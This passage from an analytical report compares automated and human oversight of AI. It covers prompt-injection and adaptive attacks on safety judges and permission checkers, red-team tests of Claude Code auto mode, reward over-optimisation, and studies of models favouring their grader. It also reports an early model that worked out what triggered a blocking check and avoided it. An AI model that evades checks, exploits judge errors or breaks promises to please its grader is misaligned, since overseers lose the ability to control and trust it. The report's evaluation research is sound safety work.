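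The same idea could work for an automated reviewer. Evaluators would estimate the probability that it approves each of several thousand bad actions, then extrapolate to the worst action among millions. It wouldn't work for human reviewers, because a person can't judge the same command 10,000 times with no memory of the previous attempts. Extrapolation can therefore suggest how often the automated reviewer will fail, but not whether people would fail less.

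### A trial that waited for the outcome

Medicine has a good model for comparing rare misses directly. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program rated the risk of cancer, and its rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

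The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. This outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the images, so a cancer that the radiologists and the program both missed still counts once it is diagnosed. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, but random assignment should have spread these about equally between the arms.

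The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading. The rate with AI support was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The result can still establish non-inferiority. With a 20% margin, a ratio of up to 1.20 is acceptable, and the whole confidence interval lies below that. The same data would have failed with a 10% margin. A trial a quarter as large with the same ratio would have failed even with the 20% margin, because its interval would have run from about 0.49 to 1.59.

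The other results favoured AI support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that sensitivity (the share of cancers found at screening) was significantly higher with AI support and that specificity was 98.5% in both arms, a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sensitivity is a weaker guide than interval cancers because finding harmless tumours also raises it, but the panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and considers finding them a real benefit.

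The researchers also ran an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

A company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning coding sessions to human or automated approval and counting the serious incidents discovered over the following months. The trial would have to be very large. The Swedish trial had only about 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women. If 1 session in 10,000 led to a serious incident, a company would need about 1.75 million sessions to observe as many events. Some harm might also go uncounted, such as a stolen password that nobody traces back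 to the agent. And the Swedish result supports a program working alongside radiologists, so it would be a poor precedent for removing people altogether.

### Weighting misses by the harm they do

Counting incidents treats a deleted test file and a deleted customer database as equal. Suppose that a person and a model each review the same 1,000 bad actions, and that the evaluators give each miss a weight according to the harm it does:

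| Type of bad action | Number | Weight | Person misses | Model misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 1 | 270 | 90 |
| Serious | 90 | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 500 | 1 | 3 |
| All misses | | | 289 | 102 |
| Weighted total | | | 950 | 1,680 |

The model misses about a third as many actions as the person, but its misses cause nearly twice as much harm. The model would rank above the person if a catastrophic miss were weighted below 135. Because the ranking depends on the weights, developers should publish the number of cases and misses at each level of severity so that readers can apply their own.

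Severity should also be judged by harm. Zhang's definition includes behaviour that was flagrant but did no damage. That is reasonable for studying how agents behave but less useful for comparing oversight, since flagrant actions may be the easiest to catch.

The weighted totals are also much less certain than the raw counts. Most of the difference comes from the ten catastrophic actions, of which one reviewer missed one and the other missed three, and that gap could easily be luck (p = 0.58). Evaluators should therefore put most of their planted cases in the catastrophic category, even though such actions are the rarest in practice. If a reviewer caught all of 300 catastrophic cases, its miss rate for such actions would be below about 1%.

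## Does the match hold when someone is trying to fool the reviewer?

Attackers can look for cases that a reviewer misses. Suppose that dangerous actions come in 100 equally common kinds, and that a reviewer always catches 98 of them and always misses the other two. Its miss rate is 2% on a random sample of dangerous actions, but 100% against an attacker who has found one of the two kinds it misses. Good results on ordinary or planted cases suggest that such weak spots are small, but they don't show how the reviewer would do against someone who searches for them.

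Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic's system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider hides in something an agent will read, such as a web page. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

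Evaluators rarely test AI judges against someone trying to fool them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that most checks of safety judges only measure agreement with people on simple, fixed benchmarks.

### Where the pressure comes from

An outsider who wants an agent to leak a password may try to mislead the agent, its permission checker or both.

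The model under review also has a reason to fool the reviewer, because it can gain from approval. Training that rewards a judge's approval also rewards whatever exploits the judge's mistakes, even if nobody intends it. An agent may also get around a reviewer while it works. Anthropic describes a case in which an automated check wrongly blocked a code change proposed by an early version of Opus 5. The model worked out what had triggered the check and avoided it. Such behaviour was rare. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. But a model that can get around a mistaken verdict can probably get around a correct one too.

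Human reviewers can be fooled too. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved far more wrong answers after the model had been trained on human feedback. An attack that fools an automated reviewer is therefore evidence against a match with human oversight only if people would have resisted the attack better.

### What attacks do to AI judges

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges, which are models trained to mark responses as harmful or safe. They used 100 responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human raters. First they had another model rewrite the responses in new styles. Then they altered the original responses in three ways meant to mislead the judge, leaving the harmful content in place. The miss rates were:

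| Judge | Original responses | Rewritten as stories | Most effective of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original responses but the worst under attack. HarmBench did best in the last column, but a stronger version of one attack raised its miss rate to 94%. With only 50 harmful responses, small differences mean little, but a change from one miss to 50 is large. These judges are also fairly old and small, and current models may well resist the same attacks.

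Eiras and colleagues report a human check for the rewritten responses but not for the deliberate attacks. The person who labelled them gave at least 99% of the rewritten responses the same verdict as before, so the change of style hardly affected the person, though it misled some automated judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger study, with human labels for 6,642 responses that four open models gave to harmful requests. Automated attacks had produced many of these responses. When the researchers balanced the sample between harmful and harmless responses, four safety judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Changing the score at which a judge calls a response harmful didn't fix this.

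This result probably makes the judges look worse than they are. To save money, the researchers had people label only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered 78% of those harmless. The sample therefore consists mostly of cases that fooled one judge, which are likely to fool others.

The study also shows how a search can find a judge's mistakes by accident. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce about ten false flags in 10,000 attempts. These errors would make the model look less safe than it is.

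### One mistake in many places

Suppose an attacker sends the same attack to 1,000 companies, and the reviewer at each has a 10% chance of missing it. If the reviewers are people who make independent mistakes, about 100 companies will miss it. If they are all copies of one model, nearly all companies may miss it, or nearly none. An attacker who has access to the same model can find out which before sending anything.

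The contrast between copies of a model and human reviewers is less sharp in practice. Copies see different projects and don't always give the same answer, and people share some weaknesses, which is why one phishing email can work in many offices. A developer who finds a mistake in a model can also correct it in every copy at once, while retraining every human reviewer would take longer.

Using several different models as judges gives less protection than one might hope. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at cases that all but one of its judges got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the remaining judge would be as accurate on these cases as on any others. Instead, accuracy for three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. Mistaken human labels may explain some of the drop, since a wrong label can make every judge look wrong. Even so, agreement among several judges is weak evidence that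 they are right about an attacked output.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

A low miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, whether or not the monitor is under attack. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 22 models acting as monitors, using 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair has one case of misbehaviour and one acceptable response to the same task. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), though some models did better than others on both.

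The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to spot misbehaviour. Training it on safety violations in code lowered its miss rate for those violations from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But its miss rate on coding tasks where a model had gamed the instructions rose to 86%. Even after training on every category in their collection, it missed 70% of cases involving unfamiliar kinds of gaming, up from 49% before any training.

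The researchers in this study did not adapt the misbehaviour to a particular monitor, and they kept only the gaming cases that two experts both recognised. A real attempt to avoid detection would probably be harder to spot. The results are still a reason for caution about repairing a reviewer by training it on known attacks, because it may get worse at catching others.

### Apollo Research's retest of Claude Code

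Anthropic arranged two outside tests of auto mode, its permission checker for Claude Code. In the first, a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then retested the checker on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

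Anthropic reports that on the held-out set, the checker now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the checker. If the checker had originally missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, it would now miss six of those 12 and about two of the other 88, for a miss rate of about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

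Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attacks or a false-alarm rate for the strengthened checker. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the checker caught more attacks partly by blocking more of everything. Apollo also seems to have used the same held-out attacks before and after the changes, so those attacks were not designed to defeat the new version. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

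Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures but discusses the danger of blocking actions too early, before they could do any harm. Apollo sells a monitoring product and invites other developers to commission similar tests. These commercial interests are no reason to dismiss the result, but a full report with case counts would make it easier to trust.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can support

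Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But repeats of a scenario are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, in one of Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, while an additional safeguard screened what the model read. About 14 of the 8,000 attempts (0.18%) succeeded, all in the same four scenarios.

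In those four scenarios, about 1.75% of attempts succeeded. If the attacker had stopped after ten attempts per scenario, as Trajectory Labs did, the test would have had about an even chance of finding no successes, even though a tenth of the scenarios were vulnerable.

What zero in 720 rules out therefore depends on how the repeats behave:

| Assumption about the repeats | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
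| All 720 attempts are independent | 0.4% of attempts succeed |
| All ten attempts at a scenario have the same result | 4.1% of scenarios are vulnerable |
| Attacks on a vulnerable scenario succeed 1.75% of the time | 25% of scenarios are vulnerable |

The first and last rows are compatible. If 1.75% of attempts succeeded in a quarter of scenarios and none succeeded in the rest, only about 0.4% of all attempts would succeed. The test is fairly reassuring about an attacker who tries once, but much less so about one who can try hundreds of times.

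All three bounds also assume that the 72 scenarios are typical of the attacks users will face. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model. Anthropic presents this as a way to make the attacks new to every model in the test, and it does make the comparison between models more even. But it also means that nobody designed the attacks to defeat the models and the permission checker under test.

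With no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so the checker may have had almost none to stop. The test therefore shows little about what the checker would do when an attack gets past the model.

An internal browser test by Anthropic is more informative. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios, and the company ran ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios when the model reasoned before acting and had no safeguards, and in none with auto mode on. Auto mode includes the permission checker and a scan of incoming material, so the test doesn't show which stopped the attacks.

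Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that auto mode was better than constant human approval but asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result (Willison, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which describes an attack designed for Opus 5 in auto mode. He reports that the agent ran an attacker's code in 60–80% of a small number of attempts. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to Constantin's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026).

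One successful attack shows that the bounds from the 720 attempts don't apply to someone who builds an attack for this particular system, though it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but those results don't establish how it would do against an attack built for it.

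### What a sound comparison needs

The attacks should adapt to the reviewer under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defeated 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original reports had given rates near zero. Outside testers have also found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found them in every version it tested of a monitor for coding agents. METR (2026) found several new ones in three weeks of testing, though none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Such tests are very useful for repairing a monitor, but a list of weaknesses doesn't provide a miss rate to compare with that of human reviewers.

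The developer should never see the final set of attacks, just as it shouldn't tune a judge on the human ratings used to test that judge. Once the developer learns the details of a set, the next round of testing needs a new one.

Evaluators should report the false-alarm rate for the same version of the reviewer on ordinary work. Suppose a change lowers the miss rate from 12% to 7% but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 4%. If 1% of actions are dangerous, for every 2,000 actions the reviewer will catch one more dangerous action and wrongly block about 59 more acceptable ones, which might lead users to turn the reviewer off.

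The human and automated reviewers should face equally strong attempts to mislead them. Using the same attack on both isn't always fair, because a hidden instruction may fool a model but not a person, while a plausible excuse may do the reverse. A better design would give two teams of attackers the same time and information, and have one try to mislead the people and the other the model. The team attacking the model could rehearse thousands of times, unlike the team attacking people. The test should allow this, since real attackers could do it too.

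No published test appears to meet all four conditions. The main tests in this section compare as follows:

| Test | Attacks adapt to the reviewer | Developer never sees the set | False-alarm rate reported | People face equal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | Partly | Partly, as the original responses were public | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Partly, as many of the tasks were public | Yes | No |
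| Apollo Research | Partly, but apparently not to the strengthened version | Yes, for the retest | No | No |
| Trajectory Labs | No | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's study of permission prompts comes closer to meeting the last condition, because it tested people and the checker on the same dangerous commands. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and nobody had designed them to mislead people or the checker.

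## Does a model trained on AI feedback turn out as well as one trained on human feedback?

Training rewards outputs that exploit a reviewer's mistakes, so two sets of labels that agree with people equally often can produce models of very different quality. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats an AI labeller as a stand-in for human judgement and examines both how well it matches people and how its bias affects what the model learns. To answer the second question, researchers have to train separate models on AI and human feedback and compare them.

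### Two labellers with the same accuracy

Suppose two labellers compare pairs of answers from the same starting model, and each picks the better answer in 80% of pairs. They would get the same agreement score even if the first labeller's mistakes were random and the second always picked the longer answer, which happened to be better 80% of the time.

Random mistakes mostly cancel out when there are enough labels. If the data contain 25 pairs that present nearly the same choice, the first labeller's majority label will be right more than 99.9% of the time. More labels don't help with the second labeller, which makes the same mistake every time. A reward model trained on its labels gives longer answers higher scores, and training against that reward model then makes the answers longer. This may improve them at first, if the starting model's answers tended to be too short. Eventually the extra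 length is only padding, but the reward keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals an answer's true quality plus independent random noise. Under simple assumptions, choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality, but by less than the score rises. If noise and quality vary equally, quality rises half as much as the score. When quality falls instead, they think the main cause is that the optimised answers have become unlike those the reward model learned from. Their example is a reward model that has learned to favour length. They had also seen models produce very long answers after this kind of training, even when a short answer would have been better.

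### What happens as training continues

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, because taking the measurements with people would have been expensive. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the large model's score. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

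They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gain in true quality, R, was close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

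Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

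The two labellers above show why the strength of optimisation matters. Suppose that the reward model trained on random errors has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and that the one trained on length bias has α = 1.08 and β = 0.35. For best-of-n sampling, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the gains in true quality are:

| Answers generated per question | Labeller with random errors | Labeller that favours length |
|---|---|---|
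| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern could easily occur. A comparison at n = 4 would show a tie, but a developer who then optimised much harder would get a far worse model from the second set of labels.

Over-optimisation also occurs with human feedback. A reward model trained on human labels is imperfect too, and people approve some wrong answers because they are persuasive. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the labels were right by definition, so all of the decline came from the small reward models' failure to learn them. A labeller's mistakes about what people want would add to that decline. A comparison of human and AI feedback therefore has to show which labels lead to higher peak quality and how quickly quality falls afterwards.

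*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's, found a similar decline with methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length, a known bias, did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

The main hope for cheap AI labels is that having more of them will make up for their lower quality, but it is also hard to predict how far it can. Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave better results, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they didn't identify an explicit law for the effect.

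### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made the first prominent attempt to replace human labels with AI labels in this kind of training. They trained an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, and they did not use any human labels for harmlessness.

The researchers started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to written principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewrites. The new model produced pairs of replies, and another model chose the less harmful reply in each pair, following one of 16 principles picked at random. The researchers used these choices as labels to train a reward model.

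The experiment tested AI feedback only for harmlessness. The reward model learned that goal from 182,831 AI comparisons, but it still relied on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Researchers also wrote the principles, which they describe as fairly ad hoc, and the worked examples in the labelling prompts.

Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could supply good labels by having them choose between replies in 438 pairs for which the researchers had decided the right answer. They compared the models' accuracy with that of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The largest language models came close to the reward model's accuracy when they reasoned step by step. Bai and colleagues suggest that such models may be approaching the performance of crowdworkers, but this evidence is indirect because they compared the models with another automated system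 rather than with crowdworkers.

In the final test, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models replied at each step, and chose the reply they preferred. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. Each version took part in about 680 harmlessness comparisons on average, enough to detect fairly large differences. The models trained with AI labels were significantly more harmless than those trained with human labels. The paper's claim is that AI labels led to results "equaling or exceeding the performance when using human feedback to evaluate harmlessness".

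That describes the scores accurately, but the models also had different starting points. The models trained on AI labels had already been trained on rewritten replies when reinforcement learning began, while the others started from a plain pretrained model.

The instructions to crowdworkers had also changed. Those who supplied the human labels had judged only harm, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the test penalised a habit the model had learned from the human labels. The workers differed too, as the older labels came from Upwork and MTurk workers and Surge AI workers did the new tests. Bai and colleagues disclose all of this. Collecting new human labels under the new instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

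The paper also describes over-optimisation. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles. They also found that limiting the AI labeller's confidence made the labels work better.

### The direct comparison

Lee and colleagues point out that *Constitutional AI* did not directly compare the two kinds of feedback, and their own experiment controls the comparison much better. For each task, both models began from the same fine-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, which is much smaller than the labeller, and went through the same reinforcement learning. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. Accuracy below means how often a reward model predicted held-out human preferences:

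| | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels that agree with human labels | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74% | 68% | 70% |
| People prefer RLHF to the starting model | 73% | 64% | Not measured |
| People prefer RLAIF to the starting model | 71% | 63% | Not measured |
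| People prefer RLAIF to RLHF | 50% | 52% | Not measured |

On harmlessness, people rated each reply separately, and the starting model's 64% of harmless replies was well below RLHF's 76% and RLAIF's 88%.

On every task, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than the one trained on human labels, yet the final model did about as well or better. A second experiment also shows that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the final model will do. Lee and colleagues tried two prompts for the AI that labelled summaries. The prompt that gave slightly better labels (78.0% agreement with people, against 76.1%) led to a less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%). But people preferred the summaries from the final model trained with that reward model 59% of the time. The researchers rightly conclude that the real test of a reward model is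 to train with it and have people judge the result.

The human evaluation covered about 2,000 test cases across all the experiments. Three people rated each case, giving about 18,000 ratings of individual responses. For summaries and helpful replies, they ranked the responses without ties.

Lee and colleagues set no margin for equal preference, but we can estimate how a test with one might have gone. If the direct comparison of summaries used 500 cases, each counted once, the 95% confidence interval around 50% would run from about 45.6% to 54.4%, and RLAIF would pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. But the researchers also estimated that RLAIF's win rate would fall to 47% if the summaries were equal in length. The interval would then start at about 42.6%, and RLAIF would fail. The adjustment is rough, as they acknowledge, but the summary results are consistent with either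 a match or a small shortfall.

Length also accounts for much of the improvement over the starting model. At equal length, RLHF's win rate on summaries falls from 73% to 61% and RLAIF's from 71% to 59%, which cuts each model's lead by more than half. Human labels seem to have encouraged longer summaries about as much as AI labels did. On harmlessness, RLAIF still beats RLHF after the adjustment, 91% to 78%.

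The study compared the models at only one strength of optimisation. For each training run, the researchers chose four versions with high rewards, had a language model compare their outputs with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples before picking one. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but it doesn't show whether AI or human feedback would hold up better under more training.

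The results are also averages, and the paper doesn't break them down by group of raters or by how serious the harmful replies were. A model could give fewer harmful replies overall but more of the worst kind. The harmlessness prompts came from conversations in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad replies, so the test included some attacks, but nobody had designed them for these models.

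The human labels used for comparison came from existing public datasets, and labels from a careful panel might have trained a better model. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

The statistical review from 2026 still cites this experiment for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. But AI feedback is now used for much more than choosing between two answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training in which AI judges score answers against written rubrics, for tasks where no program can check the answer. An equal win rate on Reddit summaries is weak evidence about that kind of training.

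### Gains that come from a weak starting model

A large improvement over the starting model can also reflect a weak starting model more than good feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open models first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then received feedback from GPT-4, a much stronger model. They asked whether imitating GPT-4's answers from the beginning would work just as well.

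The researchers trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on the same set of prompts. For models trained on GPT-3.5's answers, adding feedback from GPT-4 often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But models trained only on GPT-4's answers did at least as well as those trained on GPT-3.5's answers and GPT-4's feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

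One proposed explanation is that feedback can only reward answers the model already produces. In a simulation, the teacher's answers were around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. Training the student on comparisons between its own answers improved it, but less than training it to copy the teacher, because the comparisons included hardly any very good answers.

The model that gave the feedback always evaluated the results too. This should have favoured the models trained on feedback, which makes their failure to win more striking. But no people judged the results, and no model was trained on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to RLHF, where people may find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

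Their criticism suggests that the starting point made the test too easy, though it doesn't explain why RLAIF and RLHF tied, since both models had the same starting point. The starting model for summaries had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those users' summaries 79% of the time. This left plenty of room for improvement, even with poor labels. When Lee and colleagues used a much smaller labeller, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, the trained model still beat the starting model 68% of the time. With the better labeller, which agreed on 78%, the trained model won 71% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison that can barely distinguish good AI labels from poor ones may also miss a difference between AI labels and human ones.

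### Sending the hard comparisons to people

Developers can use both AI and human feedback to train a model. Simply mixing the two did not help in Lee and colleagues' study, where a model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human feedback alone. A more promising approach is to have people label only the comparisons that the AI has probably labeled wrong.

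Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in four steps:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. For each pair, the system subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. A large positive number means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label.
3. The system keeps the labels with strong agreement, reverses those with strong disagreement and sends some of the doubtful pairs to people.
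4. A new reward model learns from the corrected data, and the process repeats.

On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with only 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data, possibly because the selection removed some of the noise in the human labels.

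This method should work best for isolated mistakes. A consistent bias is harder to find because the reward model learns it too, so its scores match the biased labels. If the labeller always favours length, the match would be strongest on pairs where one answer is much longer, and a person would be least likely to see those pairs.

Xu and colleagues had people check a small sample of the labels and found strong agreement, but the sample was less than 0.1% of the data, which for 90,000 pairs is fewer than 90. A check that size would expose a labeller that was wrong on 20% of the pairs. If a bias spoiled only 2% of them, people would see one or two mistakes and might well ignore them. A larger random sample of the accepted labels would therefore be worth checking, especially before a long training run that could amplify the bias.

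### Models that side with their grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. When the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these two kinds of model apart.

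They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. The documents for one copy claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The promise-breaking rates were:

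| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models' tendency to follow the grader over users or developers also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that the models had become more sensitive to the grader specifically, not only to instructions in general.

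The study doesn't show that AI feedback is worse than human feedback, because the graders were automated and no comparison model was trained on human ratings. Training on human approval might well teach a model to please people in the same way. The versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

Good evaluation scores can be misleading. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues its grader's approval may do well on an alignment test because it can infer what the evaluator wants. Two models could therefore get the same ratings from people and still behave very differently when nobody is checking.

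### What a full outcome test would involve

A full test would start with one model, preferably one already trained on very good examples, and train one copy on human feedback and another on AI feedback. Both copies would get the same prompts and the same amount of training. The test should also repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs with identical labels can turn out differently.

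AI and human feedback should be compared with equal numbers of labels and again with equal spending. The first comparison tests whether the AI's labels are as good as people's, and the second tests which gives better results for the money. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023, $10,000 would buy about 15,000 human labels or 167,000 AI labels, so AI feedback could do worse in the first comparison but better in the second. More labels won't remove a consistent bias, though, so the equal-spending comparison also needs long training runs.

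Evaluators should compare the models at several strengths of optimisation, including some beyond the point where quality starts to fall. Otherwise they might test only at the one strength where the two models happen to perform equally well. Training a third model on deliberately poor labels would also help. If evaluators could not tell that model from the others, a tie between human and AI feedback would be very weak evidence that the two work equally well.

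The people who judge the final models should not know which model wrote which answer, and should not have supplied the training labels. The comparison also needs enough cases and a margin, fixed in advance, for how much worse the model trained on AI feedback may do. If the two models are equally good, a study needs about 780 independent cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the model trained on AI feedback wins at least 45% of direct comparisons. That figure covers one task at one strength of optimisation. Reporting results separately for each group of users, testing with adaptive attacks, and planting serious cases would each require more cases.

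Evaluators could also apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to both models. They would give copies of each model opposite beliefs about what its grader, human or AI, rewards, and measure how much its behaviour changes. If the behaviour of the model trained on AI feedback changed much more than that of the other model, equal ratings in the blind test would not be enough to show that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

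## How have AI graders been shown to match expert raters?

To show that an AI grader is good enough, developers often publish its rate of agreement with people alongside the rate of agreement between people. Prominent examples cover chatbot answers, content moderation, medical advice and professional work.

### Chatbot answers: MT-Bench

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early and much-cited claim that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans".

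MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. For pairs of answers, 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better one or called a tie, which gave about 3,000 votes. The researchers then calculated how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict. The results for the first question were:

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
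|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The figures for the follow-up questions were similar. In both rows, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which supports the claim of a match. But the "more than 80%" figure depends on leaving out ties, which removes about a third of the votes, probably including many of the hardest comparisons, and makes agreement by chance more likely. GPT-4's four-point lead over people is too small to show that it was better, since the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to eight points even if every vote were independent.

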